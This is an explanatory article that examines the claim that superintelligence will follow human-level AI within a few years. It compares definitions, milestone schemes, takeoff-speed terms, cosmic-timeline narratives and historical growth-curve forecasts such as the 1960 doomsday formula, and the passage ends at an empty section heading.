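# The claim that superintelligence will follow human-level AI within a few years

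## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Some AI researchers, philosophers and company executives expect it within a few years, or even a few months, of AI reaching the human level. Their main reason is that AI able to do AI research could build better AI, which could then build even better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, but for decades the idea interested mostly specialists. By September 2026, a US senator and a US representative were planning a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

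### The story in four parts

People who make the claim tend to present it as the end of a story that begins far in the past. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) credited humanity's dominant position on Earth to the brain rather than to muscles or teeth, and called brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Longer versions of the story start with the first living cells or the Big Bang.

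*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of acceleration with the present. It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

Another part of the claim is that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will be short. In his essay answering a question from the website Edge, Bostrom wrote that nobody was in a position to know whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but he thought the step from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker".

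Lifland and colleagues end the story by calling it incredibly urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Any of these parts can be true without the others. For example, a historian can accept the long past and the acceleration but still expect decades to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. An executive who accepts the short gap could conclude that their company should hurry.

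### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do. Writers differ on which work and which people to include in the comparison. OpenAI uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at least met this definition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably.

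In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and set the bar for human-level AI at a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) set a much higher bar. They asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two questions should have had similar answers. Grace and colleagues suspected that the wording had an effect but could not say for certain what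 caused the gap of almost seventy years.

Human-level AI research is a narrower milestone, at which AI systems do AI research as well as human researchers. The argument for a short gap depends only on this milestone, since a machine can design a better machine without being able to draft a will or sell a house. This milestone may or may not come before the broader one. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, which includes AI research.

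The standard definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's 2014 book as quoted by Müller and Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Another definition, which has since become common in the press, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement is a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

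The two wordings are close, but "all humans" is stricter than "humans" because it means beating the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiation. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom explicitly required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. In their survey, he and Müller asked only about machines that greatly surpass every human in *most* professions. Forecasters with that weaker end point in mind will naturally report a shorter gap.

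### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts, but their meanings have shifted. In Bostrom's book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject. Lifland, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts a takeoff of less than a year as fast in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). An eight-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast on Lifland's, and two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may expect it to take the same amount of time.

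Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. This could involve a program rewriting its own code, or thousands of AI systems working as researchers inside a company to design its next model. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Crossover could come after AI reaches human level, in which case people would still be doing most of the work early in a takeoff.

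An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Suppose the first round takes twelve months. If each round takes half as long as the previous one, all the remaining rounds fit into another twelve months. If each round instead takes a fifth longer, the fifth round alone takes more than two years. Both cases are recursive self-improvement, but only the first is an explosion. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both kinds of outcome, ranging from takeoffs that last months to explosions that fizzle out, after which superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available.

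### The date, the gap and the scale

The arrival date of human-level AI is separate from the gap, which is the time from human-level AI research to superintelligence unless a writer names another starting point. People often confuse the two. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. CBS News contrasted their remarks with an AI Futures Project estimate that superintelligence could emerge in one to ten years. But Mitchell and West were talking about how far away human-level AI is, and either could consistently believe that superintelligence would follow a month later.

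Müller and Bostrom asked separately when human-level AI would arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The median chance of superintelligence was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty. Two groups of respondents differed modestly on the first question but more on the second. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, while a group of the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. Their median chances of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI were 90% and 50%, respectively.

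A survey that asks only when superintelligence will arrive doesn't show how long respondents expect it to take after human-level AI. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of those who replied chose "in more than 25 years". Some of them may have expected human-level AI to arrive late and superintelligence to follow soon after, while others may have expected human-level AI early and then a long gap. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) accordingly notes that Etzioni's results are difficult to compare with Müller and Bostrom's.

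For example, suppose that in January 2025 two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both predict superintelligence at the end of 2035. Ann expects a gap of six months between human-level AI research and superintelligence, so she expects human-level AI research in the middle of 2035. Ben expects a gap of ten years, so he expects it at the end of 2025.

Ben can treat the milestone as a warning that leaves governments ten years to watch the new AI researchers at work, use them for safety research, pass laws, find out which laws fail and amend them. His urgent task is to have a few basic measures ready within the year. Ann has to advise governments to prepare before the milestone, because the six months after it are less time than many legislatures need to pass a single contested law. Safety tests, the rules for when to stop and the decision about who may order a stop all have to exist before mid-2035, and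 people will have to develop them on systems weaker than the ones they are for. She has ten years for this work, and good reason to spend some of that time looking for warning signs that come earlier than the milestone.

Their forecasts can also be proved wrong at different times. If Lifland and colleagues are right that fully automated AI research still lay ahead in November 2026, Ben was already wrong about the first step by then. In that case, he has to move his final date or shorten his gap to about nine years at most. Nothing so far counts against Ann's forecast. Yet in January 2025, a newspaper would have reported that both predicted superintelligence by 2035.

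Placing these events in a longer history adds nothing to either forecast. Ann and Ben disagreed only about whether the gap would be six months or ten years, and a scale chosen to make the whole of human history look brief hides that difference. If a line a hundred metres long represents the roughly four billion years of life on Earth, Ben's ten-year gap takes up 0.00025 millimetres and Ann's a twentieth of that, so both are too small to see.

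### Where the gap starts

"Human level" is too vague a starting point for measuring the time to superintelligence, so the AI Futures Project defines a series of milestones. The four that matter most here follow in the order the group expects them.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company | The company would work as fast with the AI and no human coders as with human coders and no AI |
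| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all of the company's AI research | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
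| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far outdo the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |

The main difference between AC and SAR is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. SAR is the closest of the four to human-level AI research, but it is more demanding because it compares the AI with the best researchers rather than ordinary ones. TED-AI is broader than SAR, extending beyond AI research to law, medicine and other fields. The group admits that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the step from SAR to TED-AI is the least certain part of the order.

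Suppose that AC arrives in January 2028, SAR in January 2029, TED-AI in July 2029 and superintelligence in January 2030. Superintelligence then arrives two years after AC, one year after SAR and six months after TED-AI. Three commentators who all expect these dates could appear to disagree about the gap because each measures it from a different milestone.

In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. Under the same beliefs, the gap would be shorter if counted from SAR. Its estimated length also depends on guesswork. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from AC to superintelligence takes one year with the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. The project reports that this rises to 1.75 years if his estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste is replaced with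 a colleague's lower one.

### Narrative and forecast

A forecast names an event, a date and a probability. For example, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At the start of 2028, anyone can check whether TED-AI has arrived. With many such forecasts, anyone can also check whether events that a forecaster gives a 50% chance happen about half the time.

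A narrative is an account of events in order, and its author makes choices that a forecaster does not have to make. The author selects the events, and a history of AI that runs from chess to Go to chatbots looks like a steady climb if it leaves out the broken promises in between. The author also chooses the time scale, which may be four billion years or the past eighteen months, and decides where the story ends. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and "Why two endings?" is among the topics of AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland.

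A narrative about superintelligence can persuade readers without giving a probability. According to the Future of Life Institute's petition, a number of the top AI developers openly aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". This describes what the companies want, but a reader can easily come away with a date in mind and no idea how likely it is. CBS News also reported an estimate of one to ten years, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, without giving the chance that superintelligence would arrive within that range.

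Detail makes the problem worse, because each step in a story makes the next one easier to picture, but every step that has to come true lowers the probability of the whole story. If five steps each have an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%.

The same person can offer both. In a December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later, and gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

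## The history of intelligence told on a cosmic timeline

The longest versions of the story start with the Big Bang and use a device that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. In his 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden*, and again in his television series *Cosmos* three years later, Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, the Cosmic Calendar. The Big Bang happens at the start of January 1, and the present is midnight at the end of December 31. The Solar System forms in early September, and the first cells appear less than two weeks later. Dinosaurs appear on Christmas Day, modern humans about eight minutes before midnight on the last day, and farming less than half a minute before midnight.

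Sagan used the cosmic calendar to teach people how old the universe is and how little of its history includes them. The calendar ends at midnight, which represents the present, and has no entry for thinking machines. Writers on AI keep the long history before midnight and add an entry for these machines just after it.

### What fits into one second

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one second on the calendar stands for about 438 years. The table converts other intervals, with AI research counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name.

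| Interval | Years | Time on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Since the first modern humans | 200,000 | 7.6 minutes |
| Since the start of farming | 12,000 | 27 seconds |
| AI research so far | 70 | 0.16 seconds |
| A gap of three centuries | 300 | 0.68 seconds |
| A gap of three decades | 30 | 0.07 seconds |
| A gap of three years | 3 | 0.007 seconds |

Three years and three centuries look alike on the cosmic calendar because both last less than a second, though three centuries is longer than the United States has existed. Human-level AI would also look imminent on the calendar almost regardless of when it arrived, since even the year 2400 is within a second of midnight.

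AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, argues that even in the more gradual scenarios under discussion, superintelligence would follow human-level AI within "years, not centuries". Its reasons include growing investment, the short time chess and Go programs took to far surpass the best human players, and the help AI could give to AI research. The strength of these reasons doesn't depend on the age of the universe.

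### Where the tellings begin and end

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec took up the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with clay crystals that copied themselves, and that DNA later took over from them. Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA in turn, and he wanted readers to think of the machines as humanity's children. He also argued that if evolution could produce intelligence without planning, engineers who plan should be able to as well. This argument is a reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it has no bearing on how soon superintelligence would follow.

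The inventor Ray Kurzweil divided the same history into six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by what holds information. Atoms hold it in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third and technology in the fourth. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the cosmos and "the universe wakes up". A reader who accepts the list will easily feel that the last two epochs are due, since the first four have already begun. Kurzweil also gives dates, supported by a curve of past milestones. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. According to the same account, he treats this outcome as inevitable.

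Other writers start with people, as Bostrom did when he opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with economic growth. In early prehistory, he wrote, humanity needed about a million years to expand its productive capacity enough to sustain another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that much every ninety minutes. The times shrink so sharply partly because Bostrom measures how long it takes to add a fixed amount. At the same percentage growth rate, an economy a thousand times larger adds that amount about a thousand times sooner. Bostrom wanted readers to consider that growth might speed up again, but he added that the case for a machine intelligence revolution did not need to rest on extending such curves.

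In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, with the Intelligence Age next. He wanted readers to support building the chips and power supplies that he thought it would need. He also wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days, a little over eight years, would put its arrival in late 2032. Altman did not say how long after human-level AI that would be.

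Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covers an even shorter period in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). His list begins in March 2023 with AI passing the bar exam, and continues with silver and gold medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, mathematical proofs that AI helped to write, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos finding new flaws in software. He says he wants readers to feel the future that this progress implies. His list is selective too, but it spans only three years. On that scale, a three-year gap would be as long as the whole list and a 300-year gap a hundred times longer, so readers could easily tell them apart.

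### Urban's ninety minutes and Karnofsky's galaxy

Tim Urban brought the story to a large audience in 2015 with his two-part essay *The AI Revolution*. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first part had 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second came out. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the essay among its audio readings.

In the first part, which Gizmodo republished, Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. He asks how far back the man would have to go to find someone whom the world of 1750 would shock as badly, and uses that span as a unit of progress. One unit took hunter-gatherers over 100,000 years, farming societies about 12,000 years and industrial societies a couple of hundred years. Urban suggests that the next might take only a couple of decades. But nobody can measure how shocked an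 imaginary visitor would be, so another writer could choose different dates and get a different rate of acceleration.

The second part of Urban's essay, on his blog Wait But Why (2015), shows intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees a step below humans and machines climbing far above both. Urban suggests that evolution may slowly raise intelligence until some species can build superintelligence, and he compares that level to a tripwire. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) repeats the essay's most dramatic scenario, in which an AI reaches the understanding of a four-year-old, unifies the theories of physics within an hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

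Urban offered this as something that could happen. For his forecast, he used Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked about the chance of superintelligence within two years and within thirty years of human-level AI. From those answers, he guessed that the median respondent would have given even odds of superintelligence within about twenty years. He added that to the survey's median date of 2040 for human-level AI and got 2060. The twenty-year gap in his forecast is about 70,000 times as long as the gap in his scenario, which was at most two and a half hours. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on the risks of superintelligence, agreed with most of the essay but pointed out that the belief in a very quick step was still a minority position. He also called Urban's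 claim that progress in general is accelerating "heavily debated", since it might hold for information technology but not for energy or transport.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, extends the timeline forwards in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), the first post in his "Most Important Century" series on the blog Cold Takes. He uses a timeline of the galaxy to argue that people in this century could determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. According to his summary on the blog, the timeline is based on two observations, that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually and that no other form of life seems to have done so yet.

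If both are correct, people alive today are close to the beginning of an enormous change. Karnofsky says he distrusted this conclusion for years because it made his own time so special. He came to think the alternatives were just as strange, including the view that the necessary technology will take far longer than he expects.

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky separates the claim that a civilization could one day span the galaxy from the claim that this could happen soon. Even if the technology took another 100,000 years, he says, humans would still be among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy. On Sagan's calendar, that delay lasts less than four minutes. Karnofsky's timeline doesn't establish that the expansion could happen soon, so he also argues that growth would speed up if people could copy or automate the human work that drives the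 economy.

### The argument from successive optimizers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used cosmic history to make a more serious argument in *The First World Takeover* (2008). He asked what was producing events rather than when they happened. The essay starts with nine billion years in which "nothing much happened". Some stars burned longer than others, but they didn't pass on their advantages to new stars. Evolution began when a molecule appeared that made copies of itself, with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves than the original, so they became more common and produced errors of their own.

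Yudkowsky uses the term "optimization process" for a process that can find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. He compares several such processes in a June 2008 post, titled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* on the website Read the Sequences. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. Animal brains find solutions within a lifetime, but most of what an animal learns dies with it. Language and writing let humans keep what they learn and build on it. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

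If evolution takes a million years to produce a design and a programmer takes four hours, the programmer is about two billion times faster. But this comparison is biased toward the programmer, because no engineer can yet design anything as complicated as a cat.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced millions of species while its own method hardly changed. Cells, DNA and sex were exceptions because they altered how evolution worked, and he notes that biologists divide the history of life by such events. Human inventions also accumulated quickly, but the brains that made them are much the same as those of the first farmers. In his account, all the acceleration so far has come from evolution and human brains, which barely improved themselves. An AI that could redesign itself would be different, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next one.

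This argument gives a cause for the speed-up, which Kurzweil's epochs and Urban's units do not. A new optimizer can be faster because it works differently, and AI would work differently from both evolution and people. The possibility that AI will far outpace human researchers is therefore worth taking seriously. It is harder to infer from the argument how long that would take after AI first matches them.

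The earlier optimizers took a long time to produce large effects. Animals had brains for over 500 million years before any of them built up a lasting body of knowledge. Modern humans then lived for almost 200,000 years before they began to farm. *Intelligence Explosion*, a 2012 retelling of Yudkowsky's story, describes a spirit watching the universe who could easily have taken the first human brains for a minor improvement. If AI followed the human example, dramatic results could come long after the first AI able to do research. Yudkowsky could answer that the earlier delays were long because evolution was still improving brains, whereas engineers, and later AI itself, will improve AI. That seems right to me, but it relies on claims about engineers and AI rather than on the cosmic history.

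### A short list, written afterwards

Evolution, brains and culture are three optimizers, so this history contains only two speed-ups, one from evolution to brains and one from brains to culture. Two speed-ups would be weak evidence even if someone had picked them at random, and the rate of acceleration depends heavily on who chooses what goes on the list.

If life began 3.8 billion years ago, brains about 550 million years ago and stone tools 2.8 million years ago, then Kurzweil's first epoch lasted about 10 billion years, the second a little over 3 billion, and the third almost 550 million, while the fourth has lasted 2.8 million so far. Each is shorter than the one before by a factor of between 3 and 200. If the next epoch shrinks by a factor in the same range, it will last between about 14,000 and 900,000 years. Urban's units shrink by factors of about 8 and 60, which would make the next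 one last between 3 and 25 years. Both men describe accelerating progress, but Kurzweil's epochs imply a next period thousands of times longer than Urban's units do.

Yudkowsky rejects this kind of calculation. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he says that people who extend a graph of progress over time are "drawing the wrong graph". He says they should compare how much optimization goes in with how much improvement comes out, because an AI that improves itself would increase the input. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts dates from a list of epochs. It also means that the past can't confirm his conclusion, since by his own account no optimizer has ever been able to redesign itself thoroughly. He admits this in the post, calling the argument "mere analogic reasoning" that is good at best for qualitative predictions.

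Hindsight also affects which optimizers get onto the list. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could revise some of its own rules of thumb. *Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that it made a few improvements and then stalled, and no cosmic timeline has an epoch for it. Advocates say it stalled because it was far less capable than a human. This may well be true, but it adds a condition to the pattern. A new optimizer speeds things up only if it is already powerful enough, and the list doesn't show how powerful that is.

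Commenters on *The First World Takeover* raised a related problem. Yudkowsky had stressed that nobody could have predicted the first replicator by extending earlier trends. One commenter answered that the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate, already expected a huge change from a foreseeable technology, the emulation of human brains on computers. If the next great change is foreseeable, the origin of life is a poor guide to it. Hanson accepted almost all of Yudkowsky's account of the past. Another commenter said the question was whether AI would change everything "soon and suddenly", and was still waiting for someone to explain why it would.

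In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to make the dispute easier to settle. He went through the arguments over human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs, and proposed that each side write down a formal curve for how much improvement it expects from a given investment, and say which historical observations would prove that curve wrong. That would be a real advance on a list of epochs, because evidence could then show that one side was wrong.

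### The ladder that leads to us

The story also tends to treat evolution as a ladder, with bacteria at the bottom, humans near the top and AI on the next rung. Urban writes that evolution "kept making great leaps toward intelligence" until it reached humans. But evolution branches, and most of its branches have not produced large brains. Bacteria have thrived for more than three billion years without brains. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life restarted from an early point, it would be very unlikely to produce humans again.

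The history of intelligence looks like a steady climb because people trace it through their own ancestors. Anyone able to write such a history must come from a line that became intelligent, so they would see a climb whether such climbs happen on most planets with life or on one in a billion. The ranking of animals also depends on the measure used. Ranking them by number of neurons would put African elephants above humans, since Muehlhauser notes that they have about three times as many.

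Several advocates agree that evolution has no such direction. Yudkowsky calls natural selection a "blind idiot" and says it began by accident. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) questions the belief that evolution inevitably leads to higher forms of life, and explores futures in which it keeps producing complex, intelligent organization but eliminates much of what makes that organization worth having. Their arguments can hold even if evolution has no direction. Yudkowsky needs only one case, however unlikely, to show that a slow optimizer can produce a fast one.

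Urban's tripwire is harder to defend, because it depends on intelligence rising until some species sets it off. Karnofsky, by contrast, suggests that the galaxy appears empty because intelligent life is extremely rare, drawing on a 2018 paper by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Common Dreams, 2021). If so, evolution almost never reaches the tripwire, and its having done so on Earth is not evidence that superintelligence was due next.

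## Whether past acceleration predicts a date

Several writers have fitted curves to long-run historical data and predicted a date from where the curves end. One curve, published in 1960, ended on a specific day in November 2026, so anyone can now compare it with what happened. Others use milestones in the history of life and technology, or estimates of world output since prehistory.

### Why a hyperbola has an end date

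A population grows exponentially if its percentage growth rate stays the same. At 2% a year it doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts with a million people or a billion. It keeps growing but is finite on any given date, so to get a date from an exponential curve, a forecaster has to choose a level and work out when the curve will reach it.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the population gets larger. In the simplest case, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This gives the equation dN/dt = N²/C, where N is the population, t is the year and C is a constant. The solution is N = C/(T − t), where T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, T − t shrinks to zero and N grows without limit, which mathematicians call a singularity.

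On this curve, the population doubles each time the years left before T fall by half. If 100 years are left, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into one century. The same arithmetic applies to an intelligence explosion in which each round takes half as long as the last.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, borrows a simple test from physics, plotting 1/N instead of N. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that falls to zero at date T, and departures from it are easy to spot.

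### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbola comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Models of animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* suggested that humans are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster.

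The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and arrived at this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The end date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and the authors chose Friday the 13th, which was von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since they gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. That margin covered only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, not the possibility that population would stop following it.

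The authors also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers at the time thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. The authors treated this result as a bit of fun, but it showed that the formula, which fitted two thousand years well, gave absurd results outside them.

In *Doomsday Friday*, Pielke (2026) compared the formula with the real population on the day itself. The table adds the annual growth rate that the formula requires at each date.

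| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% |

World population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), though the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it slightly above the prediction in 1994. The growth rate had peaked about thirty years earlier, in 1963, at over 2% a year, and it was below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*.

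In 1963 the formula required growth of only about 1.5%. The real population was growing faster than that, and its total stayed above the formula's until the 1990s. Anyone who checked the totals in the 1980s would have thought the formula was holding up very well, but the growth rate, which should have kept rising under the formula, had been falling for years.

### Why growth left the curve

Demographers attacked the paper as soon as it came out. Some pointed out that the population's doubling time could never be shorter than the nine months of a pregnancy, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. They were right, but under the formula the doubling time stays above nine months until the spring of 2025. Their objection proved that growth had to leave the curve at some point, but not that it would do so decades earlier. Another critic, Harold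 Dorn, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but its population totals held up for another thirty years.

The demographer Dean Spears explained why the prediction failed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Population had boomed because better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. That kind of boom can't go on forever, because medicine can prevent only so many early deaths, and parents who expect their children to live usually choose smaller families. Education, paid work and contraception also gave women more say in how many children they had. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster had described population growth correctly just as it stopped following that pattern.

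As the 1960 theory predicted, technology mostly kept pace with a growing population. But the theory also assumed that richer and better organized societies would keep having more children, and they didn't. That broke the feedback loop at a step the formula didn't represent separately.

Yakovenko refitted the curve using population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. From 1700 to 2000 he found a hyperbola with its singularity in 2030, close to the original date. But before 1700, population followed a slower curve, with its singularity in 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster in her time would have missed it by about 1,100 years, because the Industrial Revolution had not yet changed the curve.

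After 2000, Yakovenko's plot of 1/N bends away from zero. He adds a term that keeps population finite, which turns the 2030 singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year. The United Nations already estimates about 8.3 billion for 2026 and expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko used slightly lower World Bank figures, so the comparison isn't exact, but his date for the peak looks doubtful too.

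On the day itself, Pielke pointed out that the 1960 forecast was conditional. Population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and he thought the paper had in effect shown that it couldn't. The demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Researchers in Vienna marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in a palace. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reported that AI was on many people's minds there, and compared von Foerster's singularity with the one that AI companies now warn about.

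It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face and never wrote about human demography again.

### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses milestones instead of population. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The milestones start with the origin of life and include the first mammals, upright walking, spoken language, farming, writing, printing and the computer. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer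 from the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line.

Kurzweil explains this with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and technology use the products of one stage to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, for example, but now use computers to design new ones. Success also attracts more investment, which speeds up progress further. Any single technology slows down as it reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. In a 2001 essay, he predicted that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

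Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from projecting how much computing a dollar would buy, not from the milestone chart. He chose the year when machines would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. The prices are measurements, so they are much better evidence than a list of milestones. But the curve has no endpoint, so the date depends on the multiple he chose.

The physicist Theodore Modis had already studied lists of milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) and drawn the opposite conclusion. He fitted thirteen lists with both an exponential curve and an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the choice between them matters most for predictions. Modis preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and that future milestones would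 be further apart.

In later papers he accused Kurzweil of mistaking S-curves for exponentials. He also objected to the idea that the world has reached the "knee" of the curve, where it suddenly turns upwards. An exponential has no knee, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Around 2021 he added that, on the exponential trend, the previous twenty years should have included about five milestones as important as the transistor or the internet, and that he could see none.

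Modis is right about the knee and right that the data can't rule out an S-curve, but his own forecast is no more secure. His fit also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, which a list of milestones ending with inventions can hardly support. Many people would now count large language models as one of his missing milestones, but there is no agreed way to decide whether they qualify.

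### Why recent events crowd together

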